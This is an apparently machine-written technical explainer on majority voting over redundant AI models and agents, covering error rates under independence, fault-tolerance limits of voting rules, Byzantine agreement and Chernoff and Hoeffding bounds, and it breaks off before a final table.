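# Majority voting over redundant AI components: fault tolerance, exponential gains and the independence assumption

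## Combining several fallible components by a vote

Majority voting over redundant components is a way to build a system that errs less often than its parts. Several components work on the same input, another part compares their answers, and the system returns the answer that more than half of the components gave. Engineers have long protected computers and control systems this way. Machine learning researchers took up the idea later. In *Neural Network Ensembles*, Hansen and Salamon (1990) proposed ensembles of similar networks to reduce classification error, and they listed "fault tolerant computing" as a keyword. Developers now apply majority voting to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and to agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks.

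A small case shows where the gain comes from. Take three classifiers, programs that sort incoming messages into spam and legitimate mail, and let each be wrong on 10% of messages. Suppose also that they fail independently, so that an error by one has no bearing on the chance of an error by another. Out of 1,000 messages classifier A gets 100 wrong. B gets 10 of those 100 wrong as well, and C gets 1 of those 10 wrong. The same count for every combination gives this table:

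| Classifiers in error | Combinations | Messages per 1,000 | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 729 | 729 | right |
| One | 3 × 81 | 243 | right |
| Two | 3 × 9 | 27 | wrong |
| All three | 1 × 1 | 1 | wrong |

The majority is wrong on 2.8% of messages, compared with 10% for any one classifier. If each classifier fails with probability p, the majority of three fails with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Five classifiers with the same 10% error rate bring the majority's error below 1 in 100, as *Ensembles of Classifiers* notes; the exact value is 0.86%. Dietterich's *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* uses an example of 21 classifiers that are each wrong 30% of the time, and the lecture slide *How voting helps* gives their majority's error as 2.6%. As long as p is below one half, the error falls exponentially with the number of independent components. When p is above one half,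 voting increases the error. For example, if three classifiers are each wrong 60% of the time, their majority is wrong 64.8% of the time.

A *component* is one unit that produces an answer to the task, such as a model, one sample from a model, an agent, a program or a hardware module. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a component as a system that is itself made of components, down to the level where the inner structure no longer matters to the analyst. A whole pipeline of models can therefore count as one component if only its final answer enters the vote. The n components that work in parallel on the same input form an *ensemble*.

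A *failure* is a wrong output on a given input, whether by a component or by the whole system. Voting is meant to keep component failures from becoming system failures. A component's *failure probability* p is always relative to some mix of inputs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) had three AI models read pages of the European Chemicals Agency and extract the official hazard statements for each substance. The models made no errors in 58 calls on substances with a single statement, but 37 errors in 209 calls on substances with two or more. A single figure for p would therefore depend heavily on how many substances of each sort a user submits.

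The *aggregation rule* is the function that turns the n outputs into one. *Diversity and Adjudication* (Boiten, 2015) calls it "adjudication". Majority is one such rule. Others are plurality, which takes the most common answer even if it falls short of half; unanimity, which returns an answer only when all components agree; and the median, which is used for numbers. The *voter* is the part of the system that carries out the rule, and it can fail too. For a one-bit answer, the voter is a trivial circuit. For free text, it has to determine whether differently worded answers mean the same thing, which makes it a fallible AI component itself. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the agent company Lyzr, describes a voter that groups answers by similarity of meaning before counting votes.

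Failures are *independent* if the failure of some components leaves the failure probabilities of the others unchanged. In the spam example, B fails on 10 of the 100 messages that A gets wrong, the same 10% rate as on all other messages. Independence is a property of the ensemble, so it cannot be determined from the three separate error rates.

### Parts in series and parts in parallel

Components are arranged in series when the system needs all of them to work, and in parallel when it can tolerate some failures. If three components each fail independently 10% of the time, the system fails 27.1% of the time in series, but only 0.1% of the time in parallel if one working component is enough. With a two-out-of-three vote, which engineers call *triple modular redundancy* (TMR), it fails 2.8% of the time.

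The vote's error rate is 2.8% rather than 0.1%, the chance that all three components are wrong, because the answers alone don't show which one is correct. Where a reliable check exists, such as a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs, one correct answer in three is enough, and a vote makes poorer use of the same components. Voting is for tasks where agreement among the answers is the only evidence available.

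Long tasks have a series structure, since an error at an early step usually spoils the steps after it. Patel and colleagues calculate that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 10 steps without error 90.4% of the time and 100 steps 36.6% of the time. They present voting as the remedy and claim that five agents, each with a 5% error rate, bring the error per step down to 0.11%. (The full binomial sum is nearer 0.12%.) Like the spam example, this voting calculation assumes independent errors.

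Real systems mix both arrangements. The voter itself stands in series with the ensemble, because every answer has to pass through it. If the voter fails with probability v, independently of the components, then

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(majority fails).

Tunctürk and colleagues use this formula and point out that adding components cannot bring the system's error rate below the first term, v. For the three spam classifiers, a voter that fails on 1% of messages raises the error from 2.8% to 3.8%, and one that fails on about 7.4% cancels the gain altogether. Components that come before the ensemble are also in series with it. In the chemical system, one agent finds the web page, a second turns it into images, and a third reads the images. The experiment triplicated only the third agent, which does not help if the first opens the wrong page.

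### What the components can be

Boiten distinguishes replication, which runs identical systems side by side, from diversity, which runs different implementations of the same specification. The choice between them depends on the kind of fault. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical channels can protect against physical faults, assuming that hardware components fail independently. Protecting against a persistent design fault requires channels with separate designs, because identical channels all contain the same fault. A flaw that an AI model has picked up in training looks more like a design fault than a physical one, since every copy of the model has it.

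The cheapest AI ensemble consists of repeated samples from one model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can lead to different lines of reasoning and different answers. In 2023, Wang and colleagues turned this into a method called self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most frequent final answer. According to Patel and colleagues, it raised accuracy by 17.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Patel and colleagues assume that different random seeds make errors independent, which is a strong assumption because the samples share the same trained weights, prompt and training data.

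The weakest model in the chemical experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, is a counterexample. It failed on 30 of 70 calls for substances with several statements, and those 30 were all ten runs on each of three substances, so a vote over the ten runs would have masked none of the failures. The experimenters had set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so near-identical answers were to be expected. A higher temperature would have given more varied answers, but in the stylised model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), additional samples stop helping once failures shared by all samples make up most of the error.

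Using different models removes some of these shared features. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes the standard form for image recognition, in which three models classify the same picture and the majority decides. Tunctürk and colleagues built their ensemble from GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small Qwen model, and they warn that even models from different makers typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and overlapping training data. Their models also differed in reliability, unlike the three classifiers in the spam example, which all have the same p. On the harder substances, GPT-5-mini failed on none of 70 runs, Gemini on 7 of 69, Qwen on 30 of 70, and the vote on 1 of 70. The vote did far better than Qwen but no better than GPT-5-mini. The test had only nine substances, so the comparison with GPT-5-mini is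 too close to settle, but a designer who already knows which component is best needs a reason to let two worse ones outvote it.

The components can also be programs. In *N-version programming*, several programs written separately from one specification run on each input, and the system takes the majority output. This was expensive with human teams but is cheap with coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write a program that decides from radar data whether to authorise a missile launch, using a specification given to human programmers in a 1986 experiment. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed an entrance test of 200 cases, and then evaluated votes among every possible group of three. The programs differ in language and author, but the paper lists the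 specification, training corpora and overlapping model lineages as things they share, so an ambiguous sentence in the specification can affect all of them.

Lastly, the components may be reviewers who approve or reject one proposed action, such as shutting down a database copy or changing a network's security rules. The aggregation rule is then a quorum, under which the action goes ahead if, say, three of five reviewers approve. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how such reviewers can supply fewer independent votes than their number suggests. They may all run on the same model and be misled by the same prompt. Different models may rely on the same corrupted measurements. Or each reviewer may consult its own data store, while all the stores derive from a single faulty database. The last case is the hardest to notice, because inspecting the reviewers and their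 immediate sources would reveal nothing in common.

Under He and Yu's analysis, these ensembles cannot be ranked from most to least shared, with repeated samples at one end and different models at the other, because how much the components share depends on the fault being considered. Three different models that read one corrupted data stream have no protection against that corruption, whereas three copies of one model that read separate sources have some, though none against a flaw in the model itself.

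### Masking, averaging and raising an alarm

Several answers to the same input can be used to *mask* errors and to detect them, but discussions of ensembles often don't distinguish these uses. Voting masks an error when the system returns the right answer and the user never learns that a component failed. This is convenient, but Avižienis and colleagues caution that masking can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy, which is why practical designs generally detect errors as well. Suppose that spam classifier A breaks and is wrong on every message. The majority is now right only when both B and C are right, so its error rises from 2.8% to 19%, worse than a single working classifier. The system still classifies about four in five messages correctly, so without a record of the disagreements an operator might take some time to notice the failure.

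Averaging is an alternative to voting that reduces random scatter. *On Compositional Reasoning for Guaranteeing Probabilistic Properties* (2012) considers both methods for three sensors that measure one quantity with independent noise. The system can return either the arithmetic mean of the readings or a value on which two sensors agree. If each reading has variance σ², the mean of n independent readings has variance σ²/n, so small random deviations shrink. A gross error can still distort the mean. Readings of 20.1, 19.8 and 35.0 degrees have a mean of about 25, while a rule that discards the outlier gives a value near 20. However, a vote that demands exact agreement is useless for readings that never match to the last digit. The distinction between voting and averaging is less sharp in machine learning. Dietterich describes voting itself as a kind of averaging, because if many classifiers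 fit the training data equally well, a vote among them reduces the risk of picking a bad one.

Disagreement can also show where the majority is more likely to be wrong. In the table for the three spam classifiers, with only two possible labels, the classifiers are unanimous on 730 messages in 1,000 and wrong on 1 of those, or about 0.1%. They split on the other 270, and the majority is wrong on 27 of those, or 10%. A system that sent every split to a flawless human reviewer would let through 1 error in 1,000 messages instead of 28, but the reviewer would have to check 27% of the messages.

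*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the size of the split to estimate how likely the majority is to be wrong. In its model, nine workers return yes or no, and the margin m is the difference between the two counts. For a given margin, the number of wrong votes is either (9 − m)/2 or (9 + m)/2, and the majority errs only in the second case. If the workers fail independently with probability p, a majority with margin m is wrong with probability pᵐ/(pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ), so a wider margin makes an error much less likely. For open-ended text, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a related measure in 2024, semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread over the groups as a warning that the model is making things up. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a human reviewer but did not test this, and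 they note that the reviewer would be one more component with its own failure probability. None of these methods detects an error when the components agree on the same wrong answer.

### When the formula holds

The 2.8% figure depends on both the 10% error rates and the assumption of independence. Without that assumption, a majority vote of three classifiers with the same error rates can be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 15% of messages. The vote is never wrong if no two classifiers err on the same message, and it is wrong on 10% of messages if all three always err together. It is wrong on 15% if the errors always fall in pairs, with A and B failing together on 5% of messages, A and C on another 5%, and B and C on a further 5%. Adding more classifiers may not help either. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) shows that any number of voters can be the best, depending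 on how often one, two, three or more classifiers in the pool err on the same input.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines *redundancy effectiveness* as the fraction of the gain expected under independence that the vote achieves. For the spam classifiers, the expected gain is 7.2 percentage points, from a 10% error rate down to 2.8%. If the vote errs on 6.4% of messages, its redundancy effectiveness is one half. Three identical classifiers score zero, and the classifiers that fail in pairs score below zero. The independence formula is easy to compute for any n, and it predicts large gains for ensembles of even moderate size. When does adding components make the system as reliable as the formula predicts?

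## How many wrong components a voting rule can withstand

The majority vote of the three spam classifiers is right whenever at most one of them is wrong. This follows from the voting rule alone, whereas the 2.8% error rate also depends on how often each classifier is wrong and on whether their errors are independent.

Suppose n components each return an answer from a set A, and an aggregation rule turns the list of n answers into a single one. The rule is *f-fault-tolerant* if, whichever answer a in A is right, it returns a whenever at most f of the n answers differ from a. This covers any choice of up to f wrong components and any answers they return, including the same wrong answer from all of them.

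The definition adapts Schneider's definition for whole systems, from *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), a tutorial on running copies of one service on several computers. In the tutorial, a system is t fault tolerant if it meets its specification as long as no more than t components become faulty during some interval of interest. It may still work after more failures, but this isn't guaranteed. For a vote, the interval is a single input, so the count of faulty components restarts with each input. Three classifiers can therefore each make a hundred errors a day without producing a wrong majority, as long as no two of them err on the same message.

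### Majority and its limit

A majority vote over n components withstands up to f = ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ wrong ones, the largest whole number below n/2. If at most f components are wrong, more than half are right. The right components all return the correct answer a, so a gets more than half the votes.

No rule can withstand more wrong components than majority voting if nothing identifies the wrong answers. Suppose some rule could withstand f wrong components, with f at least n/2. Divide the components into two groups of at most f each, and let the first group answer yes and the second no. If the right answer is yes, only the second group is wrong, so the rule has to return yes. If the right answer is no, only the first group is wrong, so the rule has to return no. But the rule's result depends only on the list of answers, which is the same in both cases, so it can't return yes in one and no in the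 other.

The argument requires only two possible answers, so it also holds for larger answer sets. It covers rules that weight the votes by past accuracy too. It does not apply to a proof checker, because a proof checker tests the answers against something outside the list.

A majority vote can withstand one wrong answer from three components, two from five, and four from nine. Adding a fourth component to three does not increase the number of wrong answers the vote can withstand, because two wrong answers out of four can force a tie.

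Neither half of the proof uses probability. Schneider stresses that t measures only what the architecture contributes, regardless of how reliable the components are. Three classifiers withstand one error whether each is wrong 10% or 60% of the time. The guarantee also holds under any dependence between the errors, but it doesn't determine how often more than f components are wrong together, which dependence can make more frequent. In practice, according to Schneider, designers choose t from statistics on component reliability, which requires a probability calculation such as the exponential bound for independent failures.

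### Other rules

The limit of just under half applies because a wrong answer can't be told apart from a right one. If failures can be detected, one working component is enough. Schneider calls a failure *fail-stop* if the component enters a state that lets others detect the failure and then stops. When all failures are fail-stop, every answer that arrives is right, so a one-out-of-n rule can return any of them, and withstanding t failures takes t + 1 components instead of 2t + 1.

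An ensemble may have both kinds of failure. If s of its n components are silent and w return wrong answers, most of the answers that arrive are right as long as n > s + 2w. Five components can therefore withstand four silent ones, two wrong ones, or two silent and one wrong. A silent component uses up half as much redundancy as a wrong one, which is a reason to prefer AI models that return an error message instead of inventing an answer.

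When reviewers vote on whether to approve an action, one kind of mistake is often more harmful than the other. An *m-out-of-n* rule approves the action if at least m of n reviewers do. A bad action passes only if at least m reviewers wrongly approve it, so the rule withstands m − 1 wrong approvals. A good action is refused only if at least n − m + 1 reviewers wrongly refuse it, so the rule withstands n − m wrong refusals. The two numbers always add up to n − 1. With five reviewers, a threshold of three withstands two mistakes of either kind, while a threshold of four withstands three wrong approvals but only one wrong refusal.

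*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running several AI modules in parallel and acting only on what enough of them support. In its example of a self-driving car with five decision modules, four take an object on the road for a plastic bag, one takes it for a person, and the car drives on. The paper presents this as a success, but it is one only if the four are right. A majority vote gives a needless stop and a collision the same weight. Requiring four of the five votes to drive on would not change the result. Only a unanimity requirement would stop the car, and then a single faulty module could stop it at every plastic bag.

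A voting rule may also abstain. Suppose it returns an answer only if at least m of the n components give that answer, where m is more than half of n. It always returns the right answer when at most n − m components are wrong, and never returns a wrong answer when at most m − 1 are wrong. If the rule requires unanimity (m = n), it returns a wrong answer only if all n components give it, but a single wrong component can block the right answer. Consensus sampling, a method for AI models that may be unsafe, also relies on abstention.

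*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) tested unanimous voting with the minimum of two neural networks and a voter that compares their classifications. Two identical networks would differ only after a random hardware error, so the experiment paired networks that store their weights and activations with different numbers of bits. The results include an "undecided" rate alongside the true and false positives. When two networks disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison cannot identify which, so the system needs a safe action for undecided cases.

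When components return numbers, the vote should take the median, because right components seldom return identical readings. If f of 2f + 1 readings are wrong and all the right ones lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the median also lies between L and U, whatever the wrong components return. If the median were above U, it and the f readings ranked above it would all be wrong, but only f readings are wrong. The same argument rules out a median below L. For the temperatures 20.1, 19.8 and 35.0, the median is 20.1, whereas the mean is about 25.

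When a question has many possible answers, wrong components may disagree with each other. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, consider eleven programs and three possible outputs. If the right output gets five votes and the others get three each, a majority rule returns nothing, because it needs six votes. They propose plurality with random tie-breaking, which they call "consensus majority voting". Plurality is right whenever the right votes outnumber the largest group of identical wrong ones. In the worst case all the wrong votes are identical, so plurality guarantees no more than majority does, and any further gain depends on how the wrong votes are spread across the outputs.

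Plurality voting can be much more accurate than majority voting. Suppose three independent components are each right 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly between two wrong answers. Their majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one component, while their plurality is right 42.4% of the time. McAllister and colleagues prove that, if errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, adding components to a plurality vote helps when each is right more often than 1/r, where r is the number of possible answers. For yes-or-no questions, this is the familiar threshold of one half.

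It is optimistic, though, to assume that errors spread evenly across the wrong answers. In McAllister and colleagues' simulations, plurality lost all its advantage over majority when 99.9% of the errors fell on one wrong answer out of ten. Plurality also returns a wrong answer in some cases where majority would return no answer, for example when four of nine components agree on an error, three are right and two give other answers. McAllister and colleagues recommend plurality provided that a wrong answer and a missing answer do equal harm, but an undetected wrong answer is often worse.

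When the set of possible answers is very large and errors are truly independent, two matching answers can be enough, however many components there are, because two components are very unlikely to give the same wrong answer. McAllister and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Scott, Gault and McAllister. Suppose nine components are each wrong 80% of the time, and their errors spread evenly over a million wrong answers. At least two components will be right on 56% of inputs, but two will share a wrong answer on only about 2 inputs in 100,000. A majority of the nine would be right on about 2% of inputs.

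However, this rule is guaranteed to withstand only one wrong component out of nine, since any two that share an error can produce the required match. Any tolerance beyond that depends on the assumption about how errors are distributed, and McAllister and colleagues warn that the rule can lead to disaster when wrong answers coincide. In arithmetic, for instance, solvers who forget the same step arrive at the same wrong number, however many other wrong numbers are possible.

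### Nine votes, counted together or in groups

The rules compare as follows in the worst case, with nine components and nothing to show which ones have failed. The median counts as correct if it lies within the range of the correct readings.

| Rule | Right answer certain with up to | Wrong answer excluded with up to |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, plurality or median | 4 wrong | 4 wrong |
| Seven matching answers, else abstain | 2 wrong | 6 wrong |
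| Unanimity, else abstain | 0 wrong | 8 wrong |
| Two matching answers | 1 wrong | 1 wrong |
| Majority of three majorities | 3 wrong | 3 wrong |

The last row describes a hierarchy, a common layout for AI agents, in which three group leaders each collect three votes and pass their group's majority to a supervisor. Four wrong votes can make this system give the wrong answer if two fall in one group and two in another. Both groups then report the wrong answer and the supervisor follows them, even though five of the nine workers were right and a flat majority vote would have given the right answer.

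*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* compares the two arrangements on all 512 possible patterns of nine yes-or-no votes and finds that they differ on 54. In half of these, four workers are wrong in the pattern just described. In the other half, five workers are wrong, but three of them are in one group and each of the other groups has only one, so the hierarchy is right and the flat majority wrong. The hierarchy is wrong more often overall because four errors are more likely than five when each worker is right more often than not. If each worker errs independently 20% of the time, the flat majority is wrong 1.96% of the time and the hierarchy 3.02%.

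Adding levels weakens the guarantee. With 27 workers in three levels of threes, eight well-placed errors are enough to overturn the result, compared with 14 for a flat majority. With 81 workers in four levels, 16 errors are enough, which is fewer than one in five workers. *Selective Verification* proposes that each leader pass on the number of yes votes in the group. The supervisor adds the three numbers and gets the same result as a flat majority, while still receiving three messages instead of nine.

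### Silence, wrong values and conflicting messages

A component that sends its output to one voter can fail by staying silent or by returning a wrong value. Lamport, Shostak and Pease point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that a recipient can detect a missing message only by waiting for a fixed time, which requires a known maximum delay and clocks that agree to within a known margin.

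A component that sends its output to several parts of a system can also fail by sending them different values. Engineers call this a *Byzantine* failure, a term that covers arbitrary behaviour in general, including collusion among faulty components.

If a single trusted voter collects all the answers, a wrong component cannot send different answers to different recipients, so 2f + 1 components are enough to tolerate f wrong ones. Votes among language models usually work this way, with an ordinary program that gathers and counts the answers, though that program can itself fail.

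If no such voter exists, the components have to settle the result among themselves, and a faulty component can send different votes to different components. Suppose agents A, B and C vote on whether to shut down a server. A votes yes and B votes no, while C, which is faulty, reports a yes to A and a no to B. A counts two votes for the shutdown and B counts two against it, so they act in opposite ways even though both count correctly.

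Lamport and colleagues show that, with three participants, A and B cannot in general solve this problem by comparing what they received from C if messages are unsigned and a faulty participant can misreport what it heard. In their version, a commanding general sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

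Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow the order he received directly and retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Lamport and colleagues caution that informal arguments like this have often misled people in the field, and they refer to a rigorous proof of the result.

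The limit for any number of traitors follows from this case. Suppose some procedure let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f generals. One traitor among the three would control at most f parts, so the procedure would also solve the problem for three generals, which is impossible. Agreement with unsigned messages therefore needs at least 3f + 1 participants.

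Four participants are enough to tolerate one traitor. Each of the three lieutenants passes the commander's order on to the other two and takes the majority of the three values he has received. If the commander is loyal, at least two of the three values are the order he gave. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report honestly, so they receive the same three values and reach the same decision. For more traitors, the lieutenants repeat the exchange in further rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. With seven generals and two traitors, the last round alone takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages.

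Signatures that nobody can forge reduce the number of components needed. If C sends conflicting votes to A and B, B can forward the vote that C signed, and A can detect the conflict. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signed messages the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. But they can still agree on a wrong answer. If two of three components sign the same wrong answer, all three can agree that it won the vote, so a correct majority still requires 2f + 1 components.

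Networks without a fixed limit on delays also require at least 3f + 1 components to withstand f faulty ones, but for a different reason. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, by Castro and Liskov, presents an algorithm for such networks that works with up to ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋ faulty copies out of n. A recipient cannot wait for more than n − f replies, because f faulty components may never send one. But the missing replies may be from correct components that are slow, in which case f of the replies received may be wrong. The correct replies outnumber the wrong ones only if n − 2f > f, which means n ≥ 3f + 1. Signatures don't lower this requirement, because it results from missing replies rather than forged ones.

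deVadoss and Artzt carry the 3f + 1 rule over to AI and suggest four parallel modules to withstand one failure. They also allow for a dedicated voter. If the designer can trust that voter, three modules give the same protection, and the fourth is worth its cost only where the modules have to reach agreement on their own.

### When two outputs count as the same vote

All these guarantees except the median's assume that correct components return the same answer. Schneider ensures this by requiring every copy of a service to be deterministic, start in the same state, and process the same requests in the same order. Order matters because, for example, a bank account ends up with a different balance if interest is added before a deposit instead of after it. Language models that sample their output randomly are not deterministic, so two correct runs on the same input may produce different text.

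Components may also receive different inputs without anyone noticing. Lamport and colleagues give the example of two processors that read a clock while it is advancing, so that one gets the old time and the other the new. Connecting all the processors to one wire doesn't solve the problem, because a faulty sensor can send a weak signal that some of them read as 0 and others as 1.

Correct programs given identical inputs can still disagree because of rounding. Suppose a specification calls for an alarm when the pressure exceeds 100. One program calculates 99.9999 and another 100.0001. Both figures are accurate enough, but only the second program raises the alarm, and the voter receives only the yes and the no. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that nobody can guarantee consistent results when programs compare numbers of finite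 precision in this way.

If the outputs are numbers, a voter can round them or accept small differences, but both methods have problems. Rounding can make nearly equal outputs disagree, as when 2.4999 and 2.5001 become 2 and 3. With a tolerance of 0.05, the reading 1.04 matches both 1.00 and 1.08, but 1.00 and 1.08 do not match each other, so the result may depend on which reading the voter starts with. Taking the median avoids these problems because it does not require outputs to match.

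In N-version programming, two programs cast the same vote if they return the same output on the current input, even if their code differs. When the answer is itself a program, as with a coding assistant, the voter can run all the candidates on a set of test inputs and group those with identical outputs. Programs whose outputs differ only on untested inputs will be grouped together.

Free text is the hardest kind of output to vote on. deVadoss and Artzt describe a quick check in which modules compare hashes, or short fingerprints, of their outputs. A single extra comma changes a hash, so the check works for labels and commands but not for paragraphs. Grouping answers by meaning, as Patel and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but a matcher that is too strict can split the correct votes among several wordings, and one that is too lenient may count "5 mg" and "50 mg" as the same dose. deVadoss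 and Artzt recommend converting the outputs to a common format before the vote, such as a choice from a list of permitted actions or labels.

A matcher cannot help when a question has several right answers. Asked for a prime factor of 91, one component may return 7 and another 13. Pullum, in *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, calls these "multiple correct results" and lists the lack of a way to handle them as one of the factors limiting the practical use of N-version programming. They reduce fault tolerance because they split the correct votes. If the right components spread evenly over k right answers, each answer gets about (n − f)/k votes, while the f wrong components may all agree. Plurality then guarantees a right answer only if n > (k + 1)f. With two right answers, nine components withstand two wrong ones instead of four.

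One way to avoid this problem is to have a single component propose an answer and the others accept or reject it. deVadoss and Artzt describe such a scheme, in which a new component takes over as proposer if the others reject the first proposal. The reviewers then vote on a question with only one right answer, such as whether 7 is a prime factor of 91, so the limits for yes-or-no votes apply again. But all the reviewers read the same proposal, and a plausible error in it can mislead several of them at once.

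## Why the failure probability falls exponentially when components fail independently

A majority vote over n components returns the right answer as long as fewer than n/2 of them are wrong, whatever causes the errors. How often n/2 or more are wrong on the same input is a question of probability. The argument that this probability falls exponentially with n has five premises:

1. The question has exactly one correct answer, and the voter can tell whether two outputs give the same answer.
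2. The aggregation rule returns the correct answer whenever fewer than tn of the n components are wrong, where t is a fixed fraction. For majority, t = ½.
3. The voter carries out the rule without error.
4. Each component fails with probability p, and p is less than t.
5. The components fail independently.

It follows that the system fails with probability at most e^(−cn), where c is a positive number that depends only on p and t.

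The first three premises involve no probabilities. Together they imply that the system fails only if at least tn components are wrong. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct answer the main metaphysical assumption behind results of this kind. Reviewers who vote on which of two essays reads better may agree even if there is no correct answer. The premise that the voter works matters more as the ensemble improves. Nine independent spam classifiers, each with a 10% error rate, produce a wrong majority on 0.089% of messages, so a voter that fails on 0.1% would cause more errors than wrong majorities do.

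Independence is the strongest premise behind the exponential decline. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) considers five classifiers that vote on a yes-or-no decision. A wrong majority requires at least three wrong votes, so even without independence, its probability is at most one third of the sum of the five error probabilities. If each classifier has a 10% error rate, this limit is 16.7%, whereas independent errors would give 0.86%. For n classifiers with error rate p, the limit is 2np/(n + 1), which rises towards 2p as n grows. The exponential decline therefore comes entirely from independence, which real ensembles can lack. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ran 30 coding agents from one model family on 55 tasks. The agents failed 35.6% of the time on average, and their majority failed 42% of the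 time. If the agents had failed independently at the average rate, the majority would have failed about 7% of the time.

### The exact probability

Under independence, the chance that k particular components are wrong and the other n − k right is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the k components. For a yes-or-no question and an odd n, adding up all the cases with a wrong majority gives the *binomial tail*:

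P(majority fails) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

For five classifiers with p = 0.1, the chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.001 × 0.81 = 0.0081. Four errors add 0.00045 and five add 0.00001, for a total of 0.00856.

Patel and colleagues summarise the formula as O(p^⌈n/2⌉), meaning that for a fixed n and a small p the majority's error shrinks roughly as p to the power (n + 1)/2. This summary is useful for comparing components with different failure probabilities. Halving p from 10% to 5%, for example, divides the error of a majority of five by 7.4, close to 2³ = 8. But it is a poor guide to the effect of adding components, because it leaves out the factor C(n, k), which grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. When p is 0.9, p^(n/2) still shrinks as n grows, while the majority's actual error rises towards 1.

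### Deriving the Chernoff bound

The binomial tail is easy to compute, but the Chernoff bound shows more clearly how fast it falls. The bound relies on *Markov's inequality*: if a quantity is never negative and has average μ, the probability that it is at least a positive value a is at most μ/a. For instance, if messages contain 2 spelling mistakes on average, at most a fifth of them can contain 10 or more.

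Let S be the number of wrong components. Its average is np, so applying Markov's inequality directly to S gives P(S ≥ tn) ≤ p/t, which does not improve as n grows. We can instead apply the inequality to an exponential function of S, which gives much more weight to the rare cases with many errors.

**Step 1: take an exponential.** For any number s > 0, S is at least tn exactly when e^(sS) is at least e^(stn). Markov's inequality then gives

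P(S ≥ tn) ≤ E[e^(sS)] / e^(stn),

where E stands for the average.

**Step 2: use independence.** The quantity e^(sS) is a product with one factor per component, equal to eˢ if the component is wrong and 1 if it is right. Each factor has the average 1 − p + peˢ. For independent components the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so

P(S ≥ tn) ≤ [e^(−st)(1 − p + peˢ)]ⁿ.

This is the only step that needs independence, and it is what puts n in the exponent.

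**Step 3: choose the best s.** The inequality holds for every positive s, so one may pick the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives eˢ = t(1 − p)/(p(1 − t)). This exceeds 1, as a positive s requires, exactly when p < t. Substituting it gives

P(S ≥ tn) ≤ e^(−nD), with D = t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)).

D is the *relative entropy* between error rates t and p. It measures how unusual it is for components with error rate p to produce a share t of errors. It is zero when t = p and grows as the difference between them increases.

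For majority voting t = ½, and the bound simplifies to

P(majority fails) ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(n/2).

The product 4p(1 − p) equals 1 at p = ½ and is smaller everywhere else, so the bound shrinks exponentially for every p below one half.

For the three spam classifiers with p = 0.1, the best choice is eˢ = 9, so a message counts as 1, 9, 81 or 729 depending on whether none, one, two or three classifiers get it wrong. These outcomes have probabilities of 72.9%, 24.3%, 2.7% and 0.1%, so the average is 5.832. The threshold of 1.5 errors corresponds to 9^1.5 = 27, which gives a bound of 5.832/27 = 0.216 on the probability that the majority is wrong. The true probability is 0.028. Much of the gap arises because the number of errors must be whole. With a threshold of two errors and the best s for it, the bound is 0.061.

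### Hoeffding's simpler bound

Hoeffding's inequality, which many papers on AI ensembles use, replaces D by the smaller quantity 2(t − p)². For majority voting it gives

P(majority fails) ≤ e^(−2n(½ − p)²).

*Debate or Vote* (2025) uses this result for language-model agents that answer independently. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) proves it for repeated runs of a model that votes on a person's behalf. But it also reports that Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people it represented, so its errors were far from independent between runs.

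For p = 0.1 the exact values and the two bounds are:

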